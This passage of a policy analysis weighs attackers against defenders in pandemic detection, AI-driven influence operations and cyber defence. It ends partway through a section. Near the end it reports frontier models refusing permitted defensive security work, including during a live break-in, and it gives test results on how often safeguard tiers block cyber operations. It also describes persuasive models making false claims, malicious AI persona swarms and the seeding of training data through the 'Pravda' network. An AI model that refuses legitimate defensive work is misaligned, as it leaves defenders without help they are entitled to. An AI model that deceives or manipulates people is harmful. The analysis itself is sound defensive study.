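Infected people shed many viruses into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. America's national wastewater monitoring system gathered data on the COVID-19 virus from more than 86,000 samples in 2023 and 2024, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*. Its data showed one new variant in several states within weeks of the variant's discovery. But most monitoring programs test for a short list of known viruses, and those tests can't detect an unrelated virus.

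Metagenomic sequencing can detect a pathogen that no one is specifically testing for, because it reads random fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then compares the fragments with known organisms and flags suspicious ones. But nearly all the fragments come from harmless sources such as bacteria. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, uses data from earlier studies to estimate how rare the viral fragments are. If 1% of a population catches COVID-19 in a week, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about 240 from the virus based on the most favorable study, and most likely none based on the least favorable. If only 0.01% catch it, the laboratory will find two or three based on the most favorable study.

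A laboratory can therefore raise the alarm sooner by reading more fragments, but this costs more. The table gives the estimated yearly cost at one site of detecting a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, if 100 fragments trigger an alarm.

| Data from | Alarm when 1% have been infected | Alarm when 0.01% have been infected | Alarm at 0.01%, searching for known viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | $144,000 | $2.0 million | $69,000 |
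| Southern California | $271,000 | $7.9 million | $287,000 |
| Ohio | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | No estimate |

In a city of a million people, 0.01% is 100 infections and 1% is 10,000. An outbreak that doubles every five days takes 33 days to grow from 100 infections to 10,000. By the two Californian estimates, a city would pay about $1.8 million to $7.6 million more each year for that extra month's warning.

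Spending more on detection improves protection. If a laboratory doubles the number of fragments it reads, it can raise the alarm at about half as many infections, which is five days earlier at the faster growth rate. If the response also starts five days earlier, half as many people will have been infected by the time it ends. Fifty sites with the more sensitive alarm would cost about $100 million to $390 million a year at Californian prices, which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic.

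Adopting better sampling and laboratory methods might help a defender more than buying more sequencing machines. The Ohio study would have needed to sequence about 600 times as many fragments as the Northern Californian one to detect the virus at the same point. Grimm and colleagues suggest that much of this difference comes from laboratory methods and from the sewers themselves, such as how much stormwater they carry.

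The last column of the table shows the effect of enrichment, which uses molecular baits to pull fragments of about 40 known respiratory viruses out of the sample. Enrichment makes the early alarm more than 20 times cheaper for those viruses, but its effect on others is unpredictable. It made norovirus, which the baits don't target, five times scarcer in one study and 25 times more common in another. A defender worried about an engineered or unfamiliar virus should pay for untargeted sequencing as well.

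The largest untargeted network in the United States is CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 sites in nine states, which together serve 13 million people, about 4% of the population. The network reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample. By the Californian estimates, one such sample a week is roughly enough to detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 with 1% of people infected, but far too little with 0.01% infected.

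CASPER has sometimes done much better than these estimates suggest. It detected measles from a single patient in an area of more than a million people, according to SecureBio Detection (2026). The group cautions that this doesn't show how reliable the network is, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed.

Speed after sampling also matters. The network's fastest result took seven days from collecting a sample to notifying health officials. SecureBio Detection hopes to cut this to five days and eventually three, and is raising money to do so. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows 2.6-fold in seven days and 1.5-fold in three. AI sorts out the clear-cut cases among the flagged fragments, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%. The same staff can therefore handle more samples, but AI can't find a virus that the samples don't contain.

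Monitoring aircraft wastewater could catch an outbreak that began far from any monitored sewer, because travelers can quickly carry a new pathogen around the world. McLaren (2026) explains in *New preprint* that detection can depend less on who is in the sample than on how much other microbes obscure the virus. Aircraft wastewater has an advantage here because human viruses made up a much larger share of the fragments than in city wastewater. SecureBio Detection calls the result preliminary.

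The group also sequences nasal swabs, and has collected more than 16,000 in Boston. The number of swabs limits how early this method can detect an outbreak. If a swab always revealed an infection, 1,000 random swabs would have a 63% chance of detecting at least one case when one person in 1,000 is infected, and about a 10% chance when one in 10,000 is.

An early alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. If officials wait ten days to confirm a strange result before they warn anyone, the outbreak doubles twice in that time, which uses up part of the head start gained from sequencing. Protection that already works before the alarm isn't affected by this delay.

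### Protection that defenders can install beforehand

Vaccine stockpiles can be used quickly but cover few pathogens. In August 2026, international agencies launched a global stockpile of mpox vaccines after poorer countries struggled to get doses in 2022 (allAfrica, 2026). These doses could save weeks or months in the next mpox outbreak but would do nothing against influenza. An attacker may also choose a pathogen that has no vaccine stockpile.

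Physical barriers work without anyone knowing which pathogen is spreading:

- Respirators are masks that seal against the face and filter the air the wearer breathes. Governments can store reusable ones for years. They protect only people who wear them properly, and hardly anyone wears one at home or while eating.
- Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles from a room, whoever is in it. They require no effort from the people inside, but somebody has to pay for equipment in each building and maintain it.
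- Germicidal light damages microbes in the air. Ordinary germicidal lamps can harm eyes and skin, so installers put them near the ceiling or inside ducts. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that penetrates skin much less, which could allow them to shine on occupied parts of a room.

These measures don't have to be perfect or universal. In the earlier example, each infected person passes the pathogen to two others after five days. If half of all transmission takes place in buildings with cleaner air, and the equipment prevents 80% of it there, transmission falls by 40% and each person infects 1.2 others. After 100 days, 100 infections become about 3,800 instead of 105 million. If respirators then prevent a fifth of the remaining infections, each person infects fewer than one other and the outbreak shrinks.

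Cleaning the air in buildings has a big advantage over synthesis screening, where an attacker can look for the one supplier that doesn't check orders. An outbreak will soon reach some of the protected buildings, and each additional building with clean air slows it further. Funding for clean air can therefore do a lot of good even if some building owners never cooperate.

The invented figures may make the task look too easy. No city has installed enough of this equipment to show how much it would slow an epidemic, and a lamp that kills microbes in a test room may work less well in a crowded bar. Some pathogens also spread too easily for these precautions to contain. To stop an outbreak from growing, precautions have to prevent a share 1 − 1/R of infections, where R is the number of people each patient would otherwise infect. That share is 50% when R is two, 67% when it is three and 93% when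 it is fifteen, as with measles among people without immunity. Clean air also does little against a disease that spreads mainly through direct contact, such as Ebola.

Respirators can still limit the harm from an outbreak that can't be stopped. If nurses, power plant operators and food distributors can work safely, fewer people die from shortages and from other untreated illnesses. Supplying 50 million such workers with reusable respirators at an assumed $30 each would cost $1.5 billion, about six times the new pledges to CEPI. A rich country could afford this, and unlike a new vaccine, the equipment could be ready on the first day of an outbreak.

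### Whether biology favors the attacker

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that attackers have a basic advantage over defenders in biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely fast, which they rarely do, much of the damage comes before the response.

He put this more strongly in a July 2026 statement quoted in *The pessimist* (2026). He worries that capable AI models may let people quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses using widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid for COVID-19 vaccines. The first doses arrived within a year, so his estimate fits only if it includes the time to vaccinate most people. He was also responding to a letter about open-weight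 models, which compete with the closed models his company sells.

The growth arithmetic supports his main point. Even if the world met its 100-day vaccine target, infections with a fast-spreading pathogen could double twenty times before the first vaccination. Using AI to design vaccines faster doesn't help much, because most of the delay comes after the design stage.

But the argument is about defenses that people organize after an attack. An air filter that is already running when the first infected person arrives doesn't depend on anyone detecting the outbreak or designing and testing a countermeasure. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary on work by RAND, accepts that attackers currently have the advantage and proposes tools such as air and surface disinfection to shift it. It also notes that defenders' only remaining advantage is access to resources, and that this may not last much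 longer. Equipping buildings with these tools is a good use of that advantage while it lasts, because attackers can't cancel out the protection by using a better AI model.

Amodei also considers air purification, far-UVC light and better protective equipment worth developing, and he accepts that technology could one day shift the balance toward defense. Until it does, he wants to rely mainly on preventing attacks. So the disagreement is mostly about how soon physical defenses could be in place and how well they would work.

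There are reasons to doubt that it will be soon. As with DNA screening, building owners who pay for the equipment would get only a small share of the benefit, so many will do too little unless governments pay for it or require it. The Course Correct describes some defensive technologies in biology as very promising, but only with careful execution and at sufficient scale. It warns against relying on them at the expense of institutions that investigate threats and stop attackers.

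Defenders probably have enough resources to contain attacks with agents that don't spread from person to person, if the drugs exist and cities can hand them out in time. They don't yet have enough to contain a fast-spreading pathogen. More money could change that, especially if governments spend it on early warning, respirators and cleaner air before an attack. Until then, a society that wants to keep the risk of an engineered epidemic below 0.1% a year must rely almost entirely on preventing the pathogen's release.

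## Influence operations: how far small operators reach and how they are countered

A false story from an influence operation spreads only if people pay attention to it and pass it on, whereas a disease can spread even among people who try hard to avoid it. The company that runs a large social media platform also decides how widely each post circulates. Defenders can therefore limit the harm after a campaign has started, which is very difficult with a contagious pathogen.

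AI could help a small operator produce content more cheaply, persuade people in conversation, or attract a larger audience. There is strong evidence that it makes content cheaper and good experimental evidence that it is persuasive in conversation. There is much less evidence that it attracts a larger audience, and cheap, persuasive messages have little effect if few people see them.

### Cheaper content

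Before the 2016 American presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran fake social media accounts that posed as Americans. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that at the campaign's height, a team of 400 people produced almost 1,000 items a week for 470 pages, accounts and groups. A language model could now draft 1,000 short posts in an afternoon for a few dollars, so one person can match the agency's output.

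*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that a propaganda website with ties to Russia produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI tools. In a survey experiment, its articles were as persuasive as before. But the site had state backing, and publishing more articles doesn't guarantee more readers.

Corsi and colleagues argue that attackers have a natural advantage because anyone can make a deepfake with accessible tools, while defenders have to coordinate across platforms and keep adapting. This is right about producing content, but distribution is different because additional posts have to compete for readers' limited attention. An operator can write everything with an open-weight model on a private computer, but still has to publish it, usually on a platform whose owner can see the account.

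### How persuasive AI is in conversation

The largest experiments come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinions by about 9.4 points in the average version of the experiment.

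Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply many facts and much evidence. Telling them to make moral appeals worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the participant's background and views added less than one point to the shift in opinion, so fears about personalized propaganda seem exaggerated. The researchers estimated that a model using every helpful technique would shift opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

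Small actors can run Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, on a laptop. It improved from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, when researchers had a second model pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. A lone operator would struggle to collect such data, but open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so an operator may no longer need the extra training.

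Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analyzed 18,978 conversations and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift on the 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Their own effect | AI's lead over them |
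|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

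A fake person who sends 300 words within a second is easy to recognize as a machine, and participants rated the slowed-down AI as more humanlike. A covert operator who wants the AI to pass for human may therefore have to slow it down and give up its lead. But the slower version still did as well as a coached champion, and one operator could run thousands of copies at once.

The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. But giving away a small bonus is much easier than changing a vote.

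### Experiments during real elections

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots could persuade voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

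The effects differed widely between countries. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans had probably already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a short chat could add little.

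*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. In the large British trials, by contrast, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. The British trials were big enough to measure this difference precisely, but their result may not hold for issues on which people have already taken sides. Both research groups found little or no benefit from tailoring.

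### How long the effects last and who took part

Most of the effect fades. In the British trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the American trial. The 2026 project followed people for longer. Five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations also disappeared within about four and a half months.

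An operator who wants to influence an election therefore has to reach people shortly before they vote, or talk to the same people repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

The experiments also removed the operator's main problem, getting people to listen, because the researchers recruited and paid participants. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the 2026 project, political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through social media has no reason to give a stranger that much time, and can leave whenever the conversation becomes dull. The trials are good evidence of what AI can do once somebody is listening, but they don't show how many people would listen.

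### The Russian campaign of 2016

The best evidence about audiences comes from an operation that used no modern AI. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. The paper estimates that at least 32 million American users may have seen posts from Russian accounts in the eight months before the election.

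The campaign was probably less influential than that total suggests. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the month before the election, the average user could see about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. In any given week of that month, the median user saw none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already supported the candidate it favored.

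Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's opinions, polarization or votes. A survey of this size could miss a very small effect, and the study covered only Twitter posts, which can't respond to a reader's objections as a chatbot can. Still, most users rarely saw posts from an organization with 400 content producers and government ties, and a lone operator who can produce text more cheaply faces the same problem reaching people.

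By election day, 75% to 80% of exposure to the Russian accounts came through retweets by ordinary users whom people already followed. A small operator could reach a large audience the same way if a popular person repeats the message, and AI makes it easy to try thousands of versions until one spreads widely.

### Campaigns that companies have stopped

When an AI developer or platform finds an influence operation, it may close the accounts and publish a report. In May 2024, OpenAI reported stopping five covert operations that used its models. It rated none of them above level 2 on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads. A campaign reaches the top levels only if it gets attention from mainstream media, celebrities or policymakers.

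Operators have since become more ambitious, as Google's discovery of the platform for 100,000 fake accounts shows. Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public, and their sources include a September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic. But many fake accounts may have no real followers, so an operation with a large number of accounts doesn't necessarily have a large audience.

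Company reports on influence operations have a serious bias because they describe only the operations that companies caught. An AI developer can't see an operator who uses an open-weight model offline, and the most careful operators are the hardest for platforms to find. The reports therefore support the claim that companies can catch some campaigns early more strongly than the claim that undetected campaigns have failed.

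### How many votes a small campaign could change

A simple calculation combines audience and persuasion. Suppose an operator's posts reach one million people and 1% of them, or 10,000, engage in a conversation with one of the fake accounts. If these conversations shift opinions by five points out of 100 on average, the combined shift equals 500 people moving from complete opposition to complete support:

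1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500.

In an election with ten million voters, 500 people are 0.005% of the electorate. The figures are invented, but a five-point effect is larger than the American election study found and smaller than the Canadian and Polish results.

Treating points as votes is a simplification, but it seems reasonable here. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed their stated voting intention. Those shares are close to the shifts of roughly 4 and 10 points among opposing voters. People may still vote differently from how they tell a researcher they will.

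The next table varies the assumptions. Each voter who switches between two candidates takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, so the lead changes by two votes.

| People reached | Share who engage | Average shift | Equivalent switches | Largest lead they could cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 2 points | 200 | 400 votes |
| 1 million | 1% | 5 points | 500 | 1,000 votes |
| 1 million | 1% | 13 points | 1,300 | 2,600 votes |
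| 1 million | 10% | 5 points | 5,000 | 10,000 votes |
| 5 million | 10% | 10 points | 50,000 | 100,000 votes |

The first row shows roughly what would remain of a five-point shift after a month. Replacing an average persuader with the best AI from the experiments would raise the number of switches from 500 to 1,300. Reaching five times as many people and getting ten times the share of them to engage would multiply the number of switches by fifty, even if the AI were no more persuasive. Audience size and engagement can vary much more than persuasiveness, so platforms have more to gain from limiting reach than from making every message less convincing.

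Switching 500 votes could change the winner of a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 people switching from him to Al Gore would have reversed the result. An operator can't usually know in advance which election will be that close. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to a million votes out of ten million, and the operator's candidate is equally likely to be ahead or behind. A campaign that switches 500 votes then has a 0.05% chance of changing the winner, and one that switches 50,000 has a 5% chance.

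If operators ran such a campaign in 100 similar elections, the 0.05% chance of changing each result would add up to about a 5% chance of changing at least one. The calculation also assumes that nobody campaigns on the other side, but official campaigns talk to far more voters than this operator does, and some of them use AI too.

AI has removed much of the labor cost of holding conversations. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take people about 2,300 hours. That would cost more than £320,000 at the £140 an hour the researchers paid canvassers, or £28,000 at the £12 an hour they paid ordinary online workers. An AI could hold the same conversations for a small fraction of even the lower amount, but the operator would still have to find 10,000 people who want to talk.

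### Detecting fake accounts

Platforms look for fake accounts in three main ways.

- Content. Many older campaigns posted the same text from hundreds of accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls "CopyPasta". Repetition works because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. Software can easily find identical texts, but a language model can reword the claim for each account and keep much of the benefit of repetition.
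- Account behavior. A platform can see when somebody created an account, which devices and networks it uses, and when it posts. An account that posts every ten minutes day and night probably doesn't belong to one person. AI agents can keep normal hours, but making thousands of devices and connections look unrelated takes more work.
- Coordination. A platform can compare accounts with one another. If 300 accounts that never interact share the same obscure links within minutes of each other, week after week, they are probably not independent.

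Each method also flags some real users. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts belong to an operator, and a detector flags 95% of the fake accounts and 0.1% of the real ones. It will flag 9,500 fake accounts and about 100,000 real ones, so if the platform deletes every flagged account, more than 90% of the deleted accounts will be real. If it deletes only accounts that are also flagged by a second, independent test with the same error rates, it will remove about 9,000 fake accounts and about 100 real ones.

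A platform's greater resources help it most when it combines tests. It has years of normal behavior to compare with and staff who can check doubtful cases, while the operator can't see which signal exposed an account. But the two tests are seldom fully independent. People who fled the same country may use the same privacy software and share the same news, so both tests could wrongly flag them.

Coordination also makes large networks easier to expose. Suppose each fake account has a 1% chance of attracting an investigation in a given month, and the investigation exposes every account connected to it. A group of 10 connected accounts has a 9.6% chance of exposure that month, while a group of 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed. The operator can cheaply replace accounts that a platform deletes one by one, but a mistake does far more damage when it exposes the whole network.

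The operator can respond by splitting accounts into small groups that use different phone numbers, connections and payment methods. These groups last longer but cost more to set up, and each new account starts without followers. A platform could make it even harder for new accounts to gain an audience by showing their posts to very few people, but this would also limit the reach of real newcomers.

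### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) warns that AI agents could overcome many of these defenses. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. One person could run thousands of such personas.

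Their main concern is false consensus. People often adopt an opinion because others around them seem to hold it. A swarm could join many communities, speak like their members, and slowly make a fringe view look common. No single account would need to win an argument, so the calculation based on conversations may underestimate the effect. Agents could also test millions of small variations in their messages and copy the ones that work.

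Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a projection, and that the Russian campaign of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the campaign's human staff limited how quickly it could adapt. Swarms remove this limit, and their varied language and posting times make it harder to find accounts that behave alike. An operator could also train a swarm to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement.

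Platforms can partly counter influence operations by controlling distribution. A persona that sounds human still needs an account, a connection and an audience, and the platform can limit all three without judging whether the persona's opinions are true. It can show unfamiliar accounts to fewer people, stop counting suspicious likes when it ranks posts, and require stronger proof of identity before an account can reach strangers. A swarm that learns from reactions also learns more slowly if few people see its posts.

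This answer depends on platforms wanting to use their power. Fake accounts can make a platform look busier to advertisers, and users often can't detect them, so a platform may profit from leaving them alone. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose independent audits and financial penalties, such as excluding negligent platforms from advertising markets. They also warn that a government could misuse such rules against platforms it dislikes.

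Stronger identity checks could exclude millions of people who have no official identification and expose dissidents who may need to stay anonymous, and criminals could still hijack verified accounts. A platform could verify that an account belongs to a person without showing the person's name to other users, or charge a small fee for each account. At $1 a month, an honest user would pay $12 a year, while an operator with 100,000 accounts would pay $1.2 million. The fee would stop most small operators but also drive away some real users.

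Control over distribution helps less against a swarm of accounts that doesn't need a large audience. A thousand accounts threatening one journalist succeed if the journalist reads the messages and stops writing. Platforms can filter messages from strangers, but by the time they have separated the swarm from real critics, the target may have left public life.

Some operators write for AI models instead of people. According to Schroeder and colleagues, the pro-Russian "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Social media companies can't prevent this, but AI developers can leave suspicious websites out of the data.

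In slow campaigns on large platforms, defenders probably have enough resources to keep a small operator's influence low, provided that platforms use them. The operator needs months to build an audience, which gives the platform time to find the accounts. This is less certain for small communities and single targets, where a modest number of personas can make up much of what people see.

### Using AI to correct false beliefs

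Defenders can also use AI conversations to weaken false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later.

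That effect lasted longer than the political persuasion in the later trials. This may be because people keep hearing both sides argue about taxes or immigration, but seldom hear a detailed new defense of a conspiracy theory after someone has answered the evidence they gave for it.

Waldron describes a follow-up in which the method still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than any special trust in AI. But Costello and other researchers reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

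A defender may lose little persuasiveness by staying honest in a single conversation. In 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model told to use made-up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A dishonest operator does have an advantage when true arguments run out, since the most persuasive models in those trials also tended to be the least accurate.

Defenders also have trouble reaching people. If an operator has misled 10,000 people and 1% of them agree to discuss the subject with a corrective chatbot, only 100 people do so. Defenders have a better way to reach people in the general-purpose chatbots that hundreds of millions already use each week. Someone who asks one of these chatbots whether a rumor is true has chosen to listen, as the participants in the experiments had.

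Schroeder and colleagues suggest that defensive agents could also post clearly labeled corrections in communities where investigators have confirmed manipulation. They want these agents to post sparingly, because thousands of defensive messages could drown out real people just as a hostile swarm would. Who may run these agents, and especially whether governments may, is both a legal and a technical question.

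### False reports that leave no time for a correction

Detection and correction take time, so a small operator is most effective with a false report that people act on immediately. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, people spread a fake recording in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. It appeared during the legally required pause in campaigning, which made it harder to answer. His party lost by about five percentage points, but nobody has shown that the recording decided the result.

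A false report during a crisis can work even faster. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value, then recovered within minutes once the agency denied the report. The hackers didn't have to build an audience because the account already had one that trusted it. AI could make such a report more convincing by adding pictures and videos, but the best defense is still to protect important accounts from intruders.

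The stock market recovered because trading continued after the correction, but voting ends when the polls close. Suppose a false report about closed polling stations reaches 100,000 people an hour and the platform needs three hours to confirm that it is false. The platform can then correct the report for all 300,000 people who saw it. They would still have time to vote if the report began spreading a week before the election, but not if it began three hours before the polls closed.

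Defenders can prepare much of their response beforehand. Election officials can tell voters in advance where they will publish any change, and platforms can agree on whom to call and who may slow the spread of an unconfirmed report. Both can also warn people about the kinds of false reports to expect. These preparations shorten the delay before a correction, but a false report that appears an hour before the polls close will probably still reach some voters uncorrected, so defenders' resources may not be enough in a very close election.

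### Private channels

On encrypted messaging services such as WhatsApp, only the sender and recipients can read a message. The platform can't check or limit the content unless a recipient reports it, and outside researchers can't measure exposure as Eady and colleagues did on Twitter. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps. American campaigns also send billions of text messages in each election cycle.

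The service can still limit how messages spread without reading them or deciding whether they are true. In April 2020 WhatsApp set a limit of one chat at a time for forwarding messages that had already been forwarded many times, and reported that such forwarding fell by 70%. As in a disease outbreak, a rumor's growth depends on how many people each recipient passes it to. If the average is 1.2, the number of new recipients per round grows about 38-fold in 20 rounds. If the limit reduces the average to 0.8, the rumor dies out.

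AI agents could get around a messaging service's forwarding limit by writing a new message to each person. But they would need many phone numbers and have to contact strangers, which the service can detect from the number of new chats and recipients' complaints. Messages from friends can be unusually persuasive, but an AI agent writing to strangers lacks that advantage unless its operator takes over a real person's account.

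Telephone networks have offered less protection. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million eight months later, and a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily, but the authorities could act only after voters had received the calls.

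## What the restrictions cost the defender in each domain

How much a restriction hurts the defender depends on whether it affects the slowest step of the defense. Maintainers take about two weeks to patch a serious open-source flaw, by Anthropic's figures, and installing the patch takes a median of another 43 days, according to Verizon. Removing an approval that takes one of those days would save less than 2% of the time. But if an approval takes a day while an intruder is copying files, the delay can give the intruder time to copy everything on the server.

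### Vetted access to cyber models

Filters on public AI models stop many requests for attack code, and defenders sometimes need that code to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. AI developers therefore offer models with fewer blocks to people they have checked. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into an existing scheme of this sort, which now has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

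- Defense Access covers responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software and checking whether suspected flaws are real. Individuals can apply as well as organizations.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Only organizations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight control. Each organization can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

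Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for the first three rows below. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate without safeguards, which the table uses as the figure for Specialized Access.

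| Access | Trials with a block | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

On this test, vetting removed all of the performance loss that the filters caused for professional testers. However, fifty trials are too few to rule out a moderate loss, because 34 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 54% to 79%. Red Team users are also still blocked from deploying ransomware or attacking high-risk safety systems, but few of them need to do either.

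The 46 blocks in the Defense tier are mostly what Anthropic intended, because the test consists of attacks and the tier is for people who don't carry out attacks. That figure doesn't measure how often the filters interrupt someone analyzing malicious software. Anthropic admits that its filters still block some permitted work in every tier.

OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers, Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, which offers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI tested how often its models completed sensitive requests, including bypassing logins and combining several flaws into one attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, the same model in Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber in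 Daybreak Red completed 95%.

Blue users get the model without OpenAI's external filters, yet their completion rate was barely higher. Most of the refusals on these requests must therefore come from the model's training, so a defender who needs such work done needs a differently trained model. In November OpenAI released a successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

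### What a refusal costs in practice

Many refusals do little to hinder an ordinary defender. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working attack on React2shell, the web software flaw mentioned earlier. The public model refuses, but offers to write a scanner that checks which version a site runs, or rules for finding traces of an attack in the site's records. For the owner of an online shop, the scanner is more useful than the attack would be.

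A working attack makes people more likely to act. Researchers used AI to help build the PHP2Shell attacks, which showed how serious a long-neglected problem was. If the AI had refused to help, the refusal could have delayed the patch by much more than the time it takes to rephrase a request.

Refusals do the most harm during a break-in, when responders have to show the model the intruder's commands and code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. For example, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were unable to use frontier models during a break-in there in July 2026. He thinks Daybreak Blue closes this gap.

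Defenders can also run open-weight models, which limits the harm from refusals. An organization that a closed model refuses to help can switch to the best open one, and loses only the difference in capability. Judging by the experiment on Windows components described earlier, it would find between a tenth and three-quarters as many flaws as with the closed model, depending on the models compared. The loss is probably smaller for reading an intruder's records, which is easier than finding new flaws in Windows.

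### Waiting for approval, and being turned down

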